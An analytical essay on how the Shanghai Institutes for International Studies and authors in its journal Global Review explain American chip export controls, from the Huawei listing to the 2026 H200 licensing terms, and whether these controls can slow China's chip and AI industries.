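# How the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies analyses US–China technology competition, export controls and decoupling

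## The institute, its publications and the American restrictions it studies

The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS, 上海国际问题研究院) is a Chinese state foreign policy think tank founded in 1960. Its first president was Jin Zhonghua, then a vice mayor of Shanghai. Since 2018 successive American administrations have restricted the sale of chips, chipmaking equipment and software to Chinese companies, and SIIS is one of the places where Chinese scholars publish on the reasons for these restrictions and how China should respond. SIIS staff write some of this work, and scholars at universities and other institutes write much of the rest, which appears in *Global Review* (国际展望), the Chinese-language journal SIIS publishes every two months.

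### Who runs SIIS and whom it advises

SIIS describes itself on its website as a government-affiliated think tank and a policy adviser accredited by the foreign ministry. It has six research institutes and eight centres for area studies, including one for the United States. It also runs a centre for cyberspace governance jointly with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body in charge of internet policy.

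SIIS expects an income of 64.46 million yuan in 2026, of which the Shanghai government will provide 56.07 million, or 87 per cent, according to the institute's official budget, *上海市2026年市级部门预算* (2026). Most of the remainder is income from its professional work. The budget classifies SIIS as a fully state-funded public institution and gives it the task of advising both the central government and the Shanghai government. It does not list technology competition separately among the institute's five research priorities: Chinese diplomatic theory, Asia-Pacific security and great-power relations, global governance, national reunification, and the Belt and Road with sustainable development.

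Xin (2019), in *Chinese Foreign Policy Think Tanks' Policy Influence*, describes a system of "dual leadership" in which the Shanghai government funds SIIS, decides its appointments and occasionally gives instructions on particular topics, while the foreign ministry in Beijing issues most of the guidance on what it studies. Xin examined the meetings that SIIS held on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and found closer ties to the central ministries than to officials in Shanghai. It is a reasonable guess that the same holds for chips, since trade and export policy are also the central government's responsibility. Xin adds that a provincial-level institute receives less information from policymakers than a central one such as the China Institute of International Studies, which belongs directly to the foreign ministry. This is a reason for caution about reading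 SIIS articles as inside information.

Most of what SIIS tells officials never appears in print. In its review of its 2025 spending (*财政项目支出绩效自评表*), SIIS counts 463 internal reports sent up through its own bulletins and through party and state offices, including the office of the Central National Security Commission. It says higher bodies took up more than half of them. Leaders wrote comments on 34 reports, or 7.34 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent. Six of the comments came from the top of the central leadership, 13 from other central leaders and 15 from Shanghai's leaders. SIIS also took on 50 commissioned projects, with a budget of 10 million yuan, for central ministries and Shanghai authorities. SIIS reported these figures in a document that justifies its funding, so they are better evidence of its aims than of its influence. *Global Review* came out six times that year, compared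 with the 463 internal reports. The published articles show how their authors argue in public, but not what SIIS has told the government about Nvidia or Huawei.

### Three kinds of text

The best evidence of an institutional position is a report issued in the institute's name, such as *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (Constructing International Rules for AI Development) (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023). SIIS's communications centre published it, SIIS holds the copyright, and the editor-in-chief was Chen Dongxiao, whom SIIS still listed as its president in October 2026. Six of the seven authors worked at SIIS, two of them as interns, and the seventh, Tian Li, was at Peking University. However, the report is about making international rules on AI ethics, safety and military use, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the institute's position on American chip controls.

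Work that SIIS researchers sign as individuals carries somewhat less weight. The institute employs them and rewards their output, but colleagues can disagree with what they write. Sun Haiyong of SIIS, for instance, wrote several articles on American technology pressure in 2019 and 2020, one of them in the institute's English-language journal, *China Quarterly of International Strategic Studies*. Cai and Wang (2025) cite Sun's work in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略*, a Fudan University study of American strategy in the technology contest. It is fair to speak of a common view at the institute when several SIIS researchers make the same argument over a number of years, but not on the basis of a single article.

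*Global Review* articles by outsiders are the weakest evidence of an SIIS view, and they make up a good deal of the journal's writing on American technology policy. *拜登政府的芯片产业政策* (The Biden Administration's Chip Industry Policy; Zhang and Tang, 2023) is by a doctoral student at East China Normal University and a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a different think tank in the same city. *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* (From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0; 2025) is by Zhu and Ling of Nanjing University. *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* (2026), on strategic stalemate between China and the United States, is by Wang and Jiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing and touches on technology only in passing.

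*拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争* (The Biden Administration's Techno-Geopolitical Competition with China), by Qin and Jiang (2023) of Fudan, has a slightly closer link to SIIS than other outside articles because it won a prize in an essay contest that the institute co-organised and that is named after its first president. The prize shows that the organisers thought well of the essay, but awarding a prize, like publishing an article, does not commit SIIS to the conclusions. Outside articles are still useful for showing which arguments the editors of a state-funded journal consider worth publishing, as long as those arguments are attributed to their authors.

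| Author | Affiliation at the time | Year | Subject | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Haiyong | SIIS | 2019–2020 | American technology pressure on China | SIIS researcher |
| Lu and colleagues | SIIS (six authors); Peking University (one) | 2023 | International rules for AI | Institute report |
| Zhang and Tang | East China Normal University; Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences | 2023 | Biden's chip industry policy | Outside article |
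| Qin and Jiang | Fudan University | 2023 | Biden's technology competition with China and its limits | Outside article |
| Zhu and Ling | Nanjing University | 2025 | American China policy from Trump's first term to his second | Outside article |
| Wang and Jiang | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | 2026 | US–China strategic stalemate | Outside article |

### How the controls work: one chip from California to China

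An export control is a rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on commercial goods with possible military uses. Some of its rules depend on the item and the country of destination, others depend on the buyer, and both kinds can apply to an advanced AI chip.

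Take the H200, a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs it in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. The first step is to establish whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence for China. BIS uses a score called total processing performance: the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 manages about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

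1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Chips that score 4,800 or more have been subject to US export controls since October 2023. The H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, scores 296 × 8 ≈ 2,370. This is below that threshold, but Washington imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025. A second measure divides the score by the chip's area to cover smaller chips that a customer could combine into a powerful system.

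TSMC could in principle ship the finished H200 directly from Taiwan to China. But the foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to a foreign-made item that meets two conditions. First, the item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Second, its destination, use or buyer must be one that the rule covers. TSMC's factories depend on American machines and design software, so an advanced AI chip made there needs an American licence to go to China.

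The rule matters even more when the designer is Chinese. The telecommunications company Huawei used to design its own processors and have TSMC make them. In 2020 Washington widened a version of the rule aimed at Huawei, which could apply even when no American firm was party to the sale. According to the Chinese state outlet Huanqiu, that year's policies required TSMC and other chipmakers to stop supplying Huawei.

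The Entity List restricts exports according to the buyer. It names foreign organisations that American officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote and can remove them only by unanimous vote. Once an organisation is listed, suppliers need a licence to send it the items specified in its entry. These are often everything under American export jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that other Chinese customers can buy freely. BIS presumes refusal for many of these licence applications. The list is narrower than a financial sanction because it does not freeze a company's assets or stop it from buying goods outside American jurisdiction.

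If the buyer is not on the list, the outcome depends on licensing policy. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, describes the terms for the H200 after a BIS regulation of January 2026. The chips must now go from Taiwan to the United States for testing before they go to China, and the American government takes a share of the sales revenue through a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States. *美国人工智能管控政策与企业出海风险* (2026), a guide for companies on a Shanghai government website, has a section on the move from "export control" to "tax control".

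The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance cites press reports that by mid-May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved purchases by about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, for a combined maximum of roughly 750,000. Nvidia had not delivered any by the time the Fudan commentary appeared on 25 May, partly because an American licence does not oblige anyone in China to buy, and Beijing had its own reservations.

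### The measures since 2018

Cai Cuihong, a Fudan professor whom the Chinese news site Guancha interviewed for Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), divides the restrictions into three stages. The first Trump administration acted mostly against particular firms and transactions. The Biden administration controlled the points in the supply chain on which advanced AI depends. In Trump's second term the government has also tried to win foreign markets for American AI systems, and officials have more discretion over individual deals. The main dates fit this scheme fairly well:

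- April–July 2018. The Commerce Department barred American firms from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for violating sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Huang (2023), in *中國對美國科技管制的回應及其影響*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, records that the ban ended on 13 July after ZTE paid 1.4 billion dollars in fines and deposit. In legal terms this was a denial order, a penalty for past violations, and not an Entity List entry.
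- May 2019. The department put Huawei on the Entity List. The wider foreign direct product rule followed in 2020.
- 7 October 2022. BIS announced controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and know-how for China as a whole, which CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, from a Washington think tank, describes as a dramatic revision. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* adds two steps on either side: controls on software for designing the most advanced chips in August 2022, and an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on equipment by early 2023.
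- 17 October 2023. BIS tightened the chip rules. The 2022 version had covered only processors with very fast links to other chips, and Nvidia had sold slower-linked models, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. The revision closed that route.
- December 2024. BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in order to fetch data quickly, along with more equipment and software tools.
- March 2025. BIS put more than 80 companies on the Entity List, most of them Chinese, as China Daily's *Tech crucial factor shaping China-US ties* (2026) reports.
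- 13 May 2025. The Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI diffusion rule and would not enforce it. The Biden administration had issued this rule in January. It would have sorted the world's countries into three groups and limited chip exports to most of them. The existing controls on China stayed in place.
- November 2025. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, Washington suspended for one year a rule from September that had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.
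- December 2025–January 2026. Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS then wrote the licensing terms.

Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), called the result a "tactical truce". Most of the controls were still in place in mid-2026, including the Entity List and the restrictions on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment. The easing applied to a class of chips just behind the newest. There was also pressure to tighten controls. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) described a tiered review of advanced chip exports alongside a programme to sell complete American AI systems abroad. In Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment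 with the American ones. Cai told Guancha.cn that by August officials in Washington were discussing whether to put Chinese developers of large AI models on the Entity List.

The January 2026 terms are the latest with firm published detail, and they may have changed by December. The suspension of the ownership rule was due to end in November 2026 unless Washington renewed it. The current BIS regulations set out the exact legal position for a sale in December.

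## Why the United States restricts technology: the SIIS explanation and the American one

Sun Haiyong of SIIS describes the American restrictions as an offensive campaign against a rising competitor, while American officials describe them as a defence against the Chinese military's use of advanced chips. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because officials in Washington have also argued that the United States needs a large technological lead for its security.

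### What Sun thinks American elites fear

In *美国对华科技施压战略* (America's Strategy of Technology Pressure on China), a 2019 article in the Beijing journal *Contemporary International Relations*, Sun argues that American elites see Chinese innovation as harmful to their country's security, to the international order and to American economic interests. Because this explanation includes security, Sun can accept that American officials sincerely fear the Chinese military and still hold that they are also protecting their country's rank and income.

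The article also compares the views of politicians, strategists and business, three groups that do not bear the same costs. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis of the October 2022 controls, reports the complaints of American chip companies. The companies had about half of world chip sales, and China was by far their largest single market. They predicted that the controls would reduce their share of world sales and leave them less money for research. Some also feared that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. Politicians who vote for a control lose none of this revenue, so an explanation that treats the United States as a single actor with a single motive will miss some of what drives the policy.

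Sun's English-language paper *U.S.-China Tech War* (2019) puts more weight on politics. Sun traces the conflict to differences in political values and geopolitical goals and to regional and global rivalry, and adds that the United States believes it holds the moral high ground. *A Conflict Without End?* (2019), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, also argues that values became part of the conflict. It says the Trump administration first focused on economic competition and security threats and later added democracy and human rights, and warns that a dispute about values would probably spread further than one about market share.

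### Offensive and defensive techno-nationalism

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own technological strength, and that the state should act on this. In a 2020 article, Sun divides it into defensive and offensive kinds according to a policy's aim, motive, measures and effect. Roughly, a defensive policy builds up a country's own technology or reduces its dependence on others, and an offensive one holds another country back. Sun classes the American "tech war" as offensive.

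Some of the four criteria are harder to apply than others. Anyone can read the measures in the Federal Register, but aims and motives have to be inferred, and they are what the two governments disagree about. Effects provide little evidence of either, because a Chinese internet company loses the same sales and processors under a ban on chips for military computing whether Washington meant to weaken China's army or its economy.

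The scheme also works better for single measures than for whole countries. In 2022 the Biden administration presented tighter export controls and $52 billion in support for the American chip industry as parts of one strategy. The subsidies look defensive by Sun's criteria, while the controls look offensive. China's record is mixed too. CSIS calls the American controls a mirror image of Made in China 2025, the industrial programme Beijing hoped would make it less dependent on Western suppliers. That aim is defensive, but CSIS says China also pursued it by stealing technology and making foreign companies hand over know-how in return for market access, methods an American official could reasonably call offensive.

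Sun also argues that Washington securitises Chinese companies, meaning that it presents a commercial matter as a security threat to make exceptional measures seem justified. The concept comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of European scholars. In their theory, someone with authority first declares that a threat endangers something valuable. An audience, such as a legislature or the public, then accepts the claim, and the government can take steps that ordinary politics would not have allowed. Huawei's case fits this sequence closely. On 15 May 2019, the day the Commerce Department announced the company's listing, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology.

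Securitisation explains how officials won support for the restrictions, but it cannot establish whether the threat was real. A government would go through the same steps whether it had found a Chinese backdoor in its telephone network or made one up. Sun's claim about the purpose of the restrictions therefore needs other evidence.

In 2021, Yu Nanping and Ji Shiming of East China Normal University, who are not SIIS staff, used the concept of techno-nationalism to analyse the semiconductor value chain. A value chain is the series of steps that turns an idea into a finished product. For chips, these include design software, chipmaking machines, fabrication and packaging, and different countries specialise in different steps. Companies spread the work across countries because it was cheaper and because no single firm could master all of it. But a country that controls an irreplaceable step has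 some power over everyone further along the chain.

Washington used that power at several steps in turn in its 2022 controls. Harithas and Schumacher (2025), in *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, a Chinese digest of a CSIS study, say it first cut off advanced chips, then the software and machines for making such chips in China, and finally the components for building those machines. They say the aim was to weaken China's AI capability in the long term rather than obstruct its current development. CSIS is an American think tank with no reason to favour Beijing's account, so this reading gives Sun's argument some support.

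### The official American case

On the day it announced the October 2022 controls, BIS gave its reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction and other military systems, to make military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses. This reasoning implies that AI processors are primarily military goods, even though they have a large civilian market.

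American officials argue that licensing sales to Chinese civilians and refusing the rest would not work, because nobody can reliably keep civilian and military buyers apart. Beijing expects civilian technology companies to support the armed forces under a policy it calls military-civil fusion. American officials also need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect buyers, and BIS complained in 2022 that host governments were blocking such checks. Under its new procedure, BIS would put a buyer on a warning list if a check had not been done within 60 days, and move the buyer to the Entity List if it had still not been done after another 60.

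Factories raise the same difficulty. Harithas and Schumacher describe an automated overhead rail that can carry wafers between an advanced plant of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and one of its plants for older chips. A licence to equip only the older plant therefore offers little assurance that the equipment will be used only for older chips. In 2024 BIS told exporters to look for such physical links.

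All this would justify keeping particular chips from the Chinese army. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, went further and argued for keeping a technological lead. His *Remarks at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022) describes computing, biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers" that speed up progress in every other field. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, an approach he called a "sliding scale", but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited Russia, where sanctions had forced the army to put chips from dishwashers into its equipment, as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

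This argument is serious because, if AI improves intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and weapons design all at once, a government cannot list the dangerous uses in advance and block only those. It can only try to make sure that its rival has less of the general capability. But the argument sets no limit on the restrictions. A government that only wants to keep certain chips from an army can tell when it has succeeded, but one that wants a lead can always seek a larger one. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, combined the two aims in remarks quoted by CSIS, calling the rules "our defensive strategy" and saying they were meant "to prevent China from getting to the next step". Sun would call preventing that next step an offensive strategy.

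### Security or primacy

The dispute is therefore over whether Washington wants to be safe from Chinese military power or to stay ahead of China in general, even where there is no military danger, an aim usually called primacy. Official statements do little to settle this, because American officials use the language of both aims. In *Remarks at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Sullivan described the 1990s as a time of American "technological dominance", and in *The Tech High Ground* (2026) he called technology the central front in a broader contest to shape the world. What governments do under different conditions is better evidence of their aims.

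| Situation | If the aim is security | If the aim is primacy |
|---|---|---|
| Washington chooses what to control | It picks goods with clear military uses | It adds goods that matter mainly for commerce |
| A Chinese buyer accepts real inspection | It eases the control | It keeps the control |
| A friendly country catches up | It leaves that country alone | It restricts that country too |
| China offers money or concessions | It refuses | It refuses, unless the sale keeps China dependent |

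The goods that the United States chose to control are mixed evidence of its motives. In 2022 BIS controlled equipment for making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and for memory chips above a comparable level, but left most older chips alone. CSIS notes that many weapons systems run on older chips, so a government that only wanted to weaken China's present arsenal would have tried to control those too. The choice therefore fits Sullivan's concern with the lead better than that narrower aim. But it could fit the narrower aim as well, because China can already make older chips and controlling them would have achieved little.

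Japan is a useful comparison for the third row. In the 1980s Japanese chipmakers overtook American ones in memory chips. Washington pressed Japan, an ally, into a trade agreement in 1986 and imposed punitive tariffs the following year, but it did not try to cut Japanese factories off from American technology. Economic rivalry alone led to trade pressure in that case. Washington has gone much further against China, and the military danger is a plausible reason.

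The United States has also not done everything it could to hold China back. The Pell Center, an American research centre, complains that Chinese organisations face far lighter sanctions than Russian, Iranian or North Korean ones and still have access to American technology and research. The center wants tougher measures and may exaggerate China's privileges, but the comparison is sound. It counts against reading Sun as saying that Washington is trying to suppress all Chinese technology.

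A more convincing account is that American officials stopped treating economics and security as separate subjects. *Assessing the Deterioration in China–U.S. Relations* (2019), by Rosemary Foot of Oxford and Amy King of the Australian National University, traces this change. China was making progress in technologies with both commercial and military value, and Washington responded with economic and legal tools. The Obama administration was slow to see the scale of the challenge but looked for ways to keep it from becoming zero-sum. The first Trump administration focused directly on Chinese innovation but could not agree on a coherent response. If Foot and King are right, many officials would be unable to say which of the two aims they were pursuing.

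### The Huawei listing

Before May 2019 the United States had mostly tried to keep Huawei out of American networks. Congress had barred the Pentagon from buying the company's network equipment, and telecommunications regulators had proposed making it harder for small carriers to buy such equipment with federal subsidies. These measures are easy to defend on security grounds, because a country has good reason to worry about who builds its telephone system.

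The Entity List went further, because it restricted Huawei's American supplies even for equipment that would never enter the United States. The formal grounds included alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. Ivan Danilin, in *米中テック戦争*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, writes that the White House had the broader purpose of stopping the spread of Chinese 5G technology and standards, which it considered unsafe and useful to Chinese intelligence. That is still a security reason, because American forces and diplomats depend on networks in other countries, but a government that wanted to prevent a Chinese company from dominating a world market would do the same.

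Later events somewhat support Sun's reading. The wider rule of 2020 covered the processors that TSMC made for Huawei's phones, which have much less to do with the safety of a 5G network. By 2024, according to Harithas and Schumacher, BIS was pursuing a "Huawei complex" of subsidiaries and partners. That year it added 140 companies to the Entity List, in a revision that also covered investment firms that had helped finance advanced Chinese chipmaking. By then the controls were aimed more at a potential Chinese chip industry than at a supplier of telephone equipment.

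Trump's remarks fit neither account very well. In May 2019 he called Huawei very dangerous from a security and military standpoint, and in the same appearance suggested that it might become part of a trade deal. A president who saw the company purely as a threat, or who was determined to hold it back for good, would not have suggested bargaining over it.

### The decision to sell the H200

The United States showed the same willingness to bargain on 8 December 2025. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, Trump presented the H200 decision as an exchange for the government's 25 per cent share, and extended it to the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. In January, BIS replaced its presumption of denial, which meant it normally refused, with a review of each case.

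Taken at face value, both Sullivan's rule of keeping the largest possible lead and offensive techno-nationalism predict that Washington would have refused to allow sales of the H200 to China. The chip scores more than three times the level at which BIS had begun to control chips. The new ceiling for case-by-case review is a score of 21,000, and the MI325X scores about 20,900, so it looks as though officials drew the line around products that companies wanted to sell.

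The conditions serve several purposes. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists checks on customers and on remote access to the chips, which fit a concern about military use. Exporters must also show that enough chips remain for American buyers, and Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing, Makes Way For Nvidia, AMD* (2026) reports a cap on shipments to China at half the volume for the American market. Those two conditions protect the American lead in computing power but do not keep any particular chip from the Chinese army.

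The most revealing detail, reported in Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), is that BIS still presumes denial when the same chips go to China from abroad. An H200 is equally useful to the Chinese military whether it comes directly from Taiwan or through the United States. Routing it through the United States lets American laboratories test it, which has some security benefit, but also lets the government collect its 25 per cent.

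The administration's stated reasons were largely commercial. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers" (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a BIS statement (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will have less reason to help Huawei create an alternative.

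Kessler's argument implies a form of primacy that does not depend on denying China technology. Washington would sell China good chips, keep the best ones, and try to preserve American companies' central place in the industry. This comes close to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. It also weakens the case for calling American policy as a whole offensive, because Sun's category fits the Huawei measures and the 2022 controls much better than it fits licensed sales. Beijing may have seen the danger of dependence for itself. On the day BIS released the rule, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought China was rejecting the H200 and outmanoeuvring the American strategy.

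## Whether the restrictions can hold China back in chips and AI

In three *Global Review* articles, outside scholars predict that American policy will fall short. Events up to December 2026 only partly support their predictions. The restrictions have sharply limited how much AI computing power China can make or buy. They have done much less to keep Chinese AI models behind American ones, and they have helped Chinese chipmaking equipment companies win customers at home.

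The articles draw little on the work of SIIS's own staff. Qin and Jiang make their own forecasts. They cite Sun Haiyong for the view that Washington treats technological superiority as part of its struggle for power with China. They also cite a 2021 article on the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that Wang Tianchan, an SIIS researcher, wrote with Cai Cuihong.

### Five dilemmas of American chip policy

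Zhang and Tang argue that the Biden administration's chip policy faced five dilemmas. One is a lack of information. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, they say a government cannot keep up with what buyers and sellers know. The administration planned its subsidies during the chip shortage of 2020, but Congress took two years to pass the law. By then makers of phone and car chips had spare capacity and TSMC was cutting investment, yet the law still paid for more factories.

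Subsidies also invite rent-seeking, the pursuit of public money by political means. Intel hired 39 lobbyists in 2022, hoping to get 12 billion dollars, and the official criteria favoured applicants that already had ample capital. Chipmakers also face shortages. TSMC postponed production at its Arizona plant by half a year because it lacked skilled workers, and the war in Ukraine halved the world's supply of neon, a gas that chipmakers need.

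The "tension" dilemma is that some American policies work against others. Securities rules make it easy for companies to buy back their own shares, which leaves less money for factories. Export controls give American toolmakers a reason to build abroad, where the rules are harder to apply. Zhang and Tang cite KLA, a toolmaker whose share of assets held overseas rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 66 per cent in 2020. But that rise came before the broad controls of October 2022, so those controls can't have caused it.

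Finally, allies have to choose sides. If they refuse to join the controls, American companies leave the Chinese market and Japanese, Dutch or Korean ones take their place.

Most of this concerns whether the United States can rebuild its own chip industry. A subsidy programme can waste money and still leave China without the machines it needs. Only the points about allies and production moving abroad bear directly on whether China can be held back, and the article was too pessimistic about Washington's chances of winning allied cooperation. The Netherlands and Japan introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so Dutch cooperation mattered more than the hesitation of many other governments.

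Zhang and Tang also predicted three further American measures:

- **Limits on American investment in Chinese technology.** Biden signed an order to this effect in August 2023. Washington had signalled it in February, so this was a fairly safe forecast.
- **Limits on imports of Chinese chips.** Washington chose something milder. In May 2024 it announced that it would double the tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50 per cent, which makes them dearer but does not keep them out.
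- **Pressure on Singapore and Israel to join the controls.** In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a commentary that draws on press reports. Zhang and Tang had been thinking of chip technology rather than rented computing power, and Israel is not among the five countries.

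### Blocking the high end and replacing the low end

Qin and Jiang describe a strategy in which Washington cuts China off from advanced chips and tools while encouraging companies to move basic manufacturing from China to India and Southeast Asia. China is strong in assembly and the processing of raw materials and is trying to move into design and advanced production. Together, the two measures would block that move and remove the industrial base China is building on.

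Analysts at the institutes expect weak alliances to undermine the American blockade on high-end technology. China has been South Korea's largest export market for a decade, and Seoul resented an American law that denied subsidies to electric cars made abroad. India stayed out of the trade talks in Washington's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. The leaders of Germany and France both spoke against decoupling on visits to Beijing.

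All of this is evidence of reluctance, but a blockade of advanced chips depends on the few countries that make the critical tools and parts, not on India or Germany's car industry. South Korea is one of those countries because Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory. The foreign direct product rule allowed Washington to restrict sales of that memory without waiting for Korean legislation.

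The argument about the low end is more persuasive. Factories that leave China push up wages and land prices in Southeast Asia, which erodes the advantage that drew them there. Skilled workers are scarce there, and industrial policies change when governments do. Automation also reduces the value of cheap labour, so some manufacturers prefer to stay where suppliers and engineers already are.

However, a 2020 index that Qin and Jiang cite does not fit their claim that China's neighbours lack infrastructure. The index, in which China came second, covers "quality infrastructure", meaning national systems for measurement, standards and accreditation, rather than ports, roads or power grids.

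They also point to China's own progress. China published almost 40 per cent of the world's AI journal articles in 2021, against 10 per cent for the United States, and Huawei held the largest share of 5G patents. These figures show a large research base but are a poor guide to whether China can manufacture AI chips, which depends on access to machines and memory.

### How long Washington can keep it up

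Zhu and Ling point to political obstacles in the United States. Democrats want to manage the rivalry and cooperate on matters such as climate change, while Republicans see less room for cooperation. Technology companies want to keep selling to China, and within weeks of the October 2022 controls, Nvidia had designed a chip for the Chinese market that needed no licence. Congress also gave research under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises the chip industry, about 7 billion dollars less than planned.

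They add that US allies compete with the United States for Chinese customers, and give beef as an example. In May 2024, as Washington raised tariffs, Beijing lifted import bans on five Australian meat producers and changed some of its American suppliers. The example works because many countries sell beef, but China has no second supplier for ASML's most advanced machines.

The same article argues that competition with China has become "anchored" in American institutions and will not change in the short term, and cites scholars who expect a stalemate of up to thirty years. This is compatible with the policy being unsustainable later, but a forecast that allows for thirty years of persistence is very hard to test.

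The record since early 2025 looks more like alternation between loosening and tightening than exhaustion. Washington withdrew the AI diffusion rule and then agreed to sell the H200, much as Zhu and Ling would expect of a government under pressure from its own companies. In November 2026 it tightened controls with the licence rule for overseas data centres. Parekh reports that Nvidia announced a halt to all sales to China on 17 November, while Beijing was blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. Trade in these chips has therefore shrunk even though Washington had agreed to allow some of it.

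### What the trade figures can tell

Zhu and Ling's main economic evidence is that China's exports grew by 7.1 per cent in 2024, to 25.45 trillion yuan. This shows that the restrictions have not crippled the economy, but controls on chips were never likely to do that. Nor does the growth rule out decoupling, since Chinese customs figures put the American share of China's exports at about 19 per cent in 2018 and about 15 per cent in 2024. Some Chinese goods probably still reach American buyers after assembly in Vietnam or Mexico.

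A more careful test comes from Shao, Jiang and Chen (2025), in *实体清单制裁对我国各行业企业的长短期影响*, a study of the Entity List from Peking University and the National University of Singapore. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares a group exposed to some measure with a group that was not:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the other group)

The method works if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The exposed group contains products from the sectors in Made in China 2025, and the other group contains the remaining products. The data cover 1,267 product categories from 2015 to 2023, excluding 2020, which the pandemic distorted.

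The estimated effect on export growth was −0.093 in 2019 and −0.067 in 2021–2023, in standardised units rather than percentage points. Shao and colleagues conclude that the damage was real but faded as the government helped companies and as clusters of nearby suppliers found substitutes.

The evidence for fading is weak. The gap between the two estimates is 0.026, smaller than the standard error of either, and Shao and colleagues report no test of whether they differ. Because the outcome is growth, a negative figure in the later years means that the targeted products were still losing ground, though more slowly. Once the researchers account for government support, the later effect (−0.123) is larger than the one in 2019 (−0.100), which fits their view that the state absorbed some of the damage and does not suggest that the sanctions themselves lost force.

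The study's estimate also probably mixes the effects of the Entity List with those of tariffs. The study sorts products rather than listed companies, and Zhu and Ling note that the American tariffs of 2018 were aimed at goods linked to Made in China 2025. The exposed group therefore faced both measures at the same time.

A less optimistic Chinese assessment came from the Institute of International and Strategic Studies at Peking University. Its January 2022 report on technological competition concluded that both countries would lose from decoupling and that China would probably lose more. The institute removed the report from its website soon afterwards. If that conclusion is right, the losses of American companies that Zhang and Tang describe do not prove that the policy is failing, because a government that wants a lead may accept losses if its rival's are greater.

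### Chipmaking equipment

The best evidence for the argument in *Global Review* is the growing share of Chinese-made machines in China's chip factories. Before the allied controls, Chinese equipment had only 10 to 15 per cent of the domestic market, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports that the share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the official target of 30, but these figures come from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which has an interest in reporting progress. Yole Group, a market research firm, gives a lower estimate of 23.2 per cent for 2025 in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, but that is still almost three times its figure for 2021.

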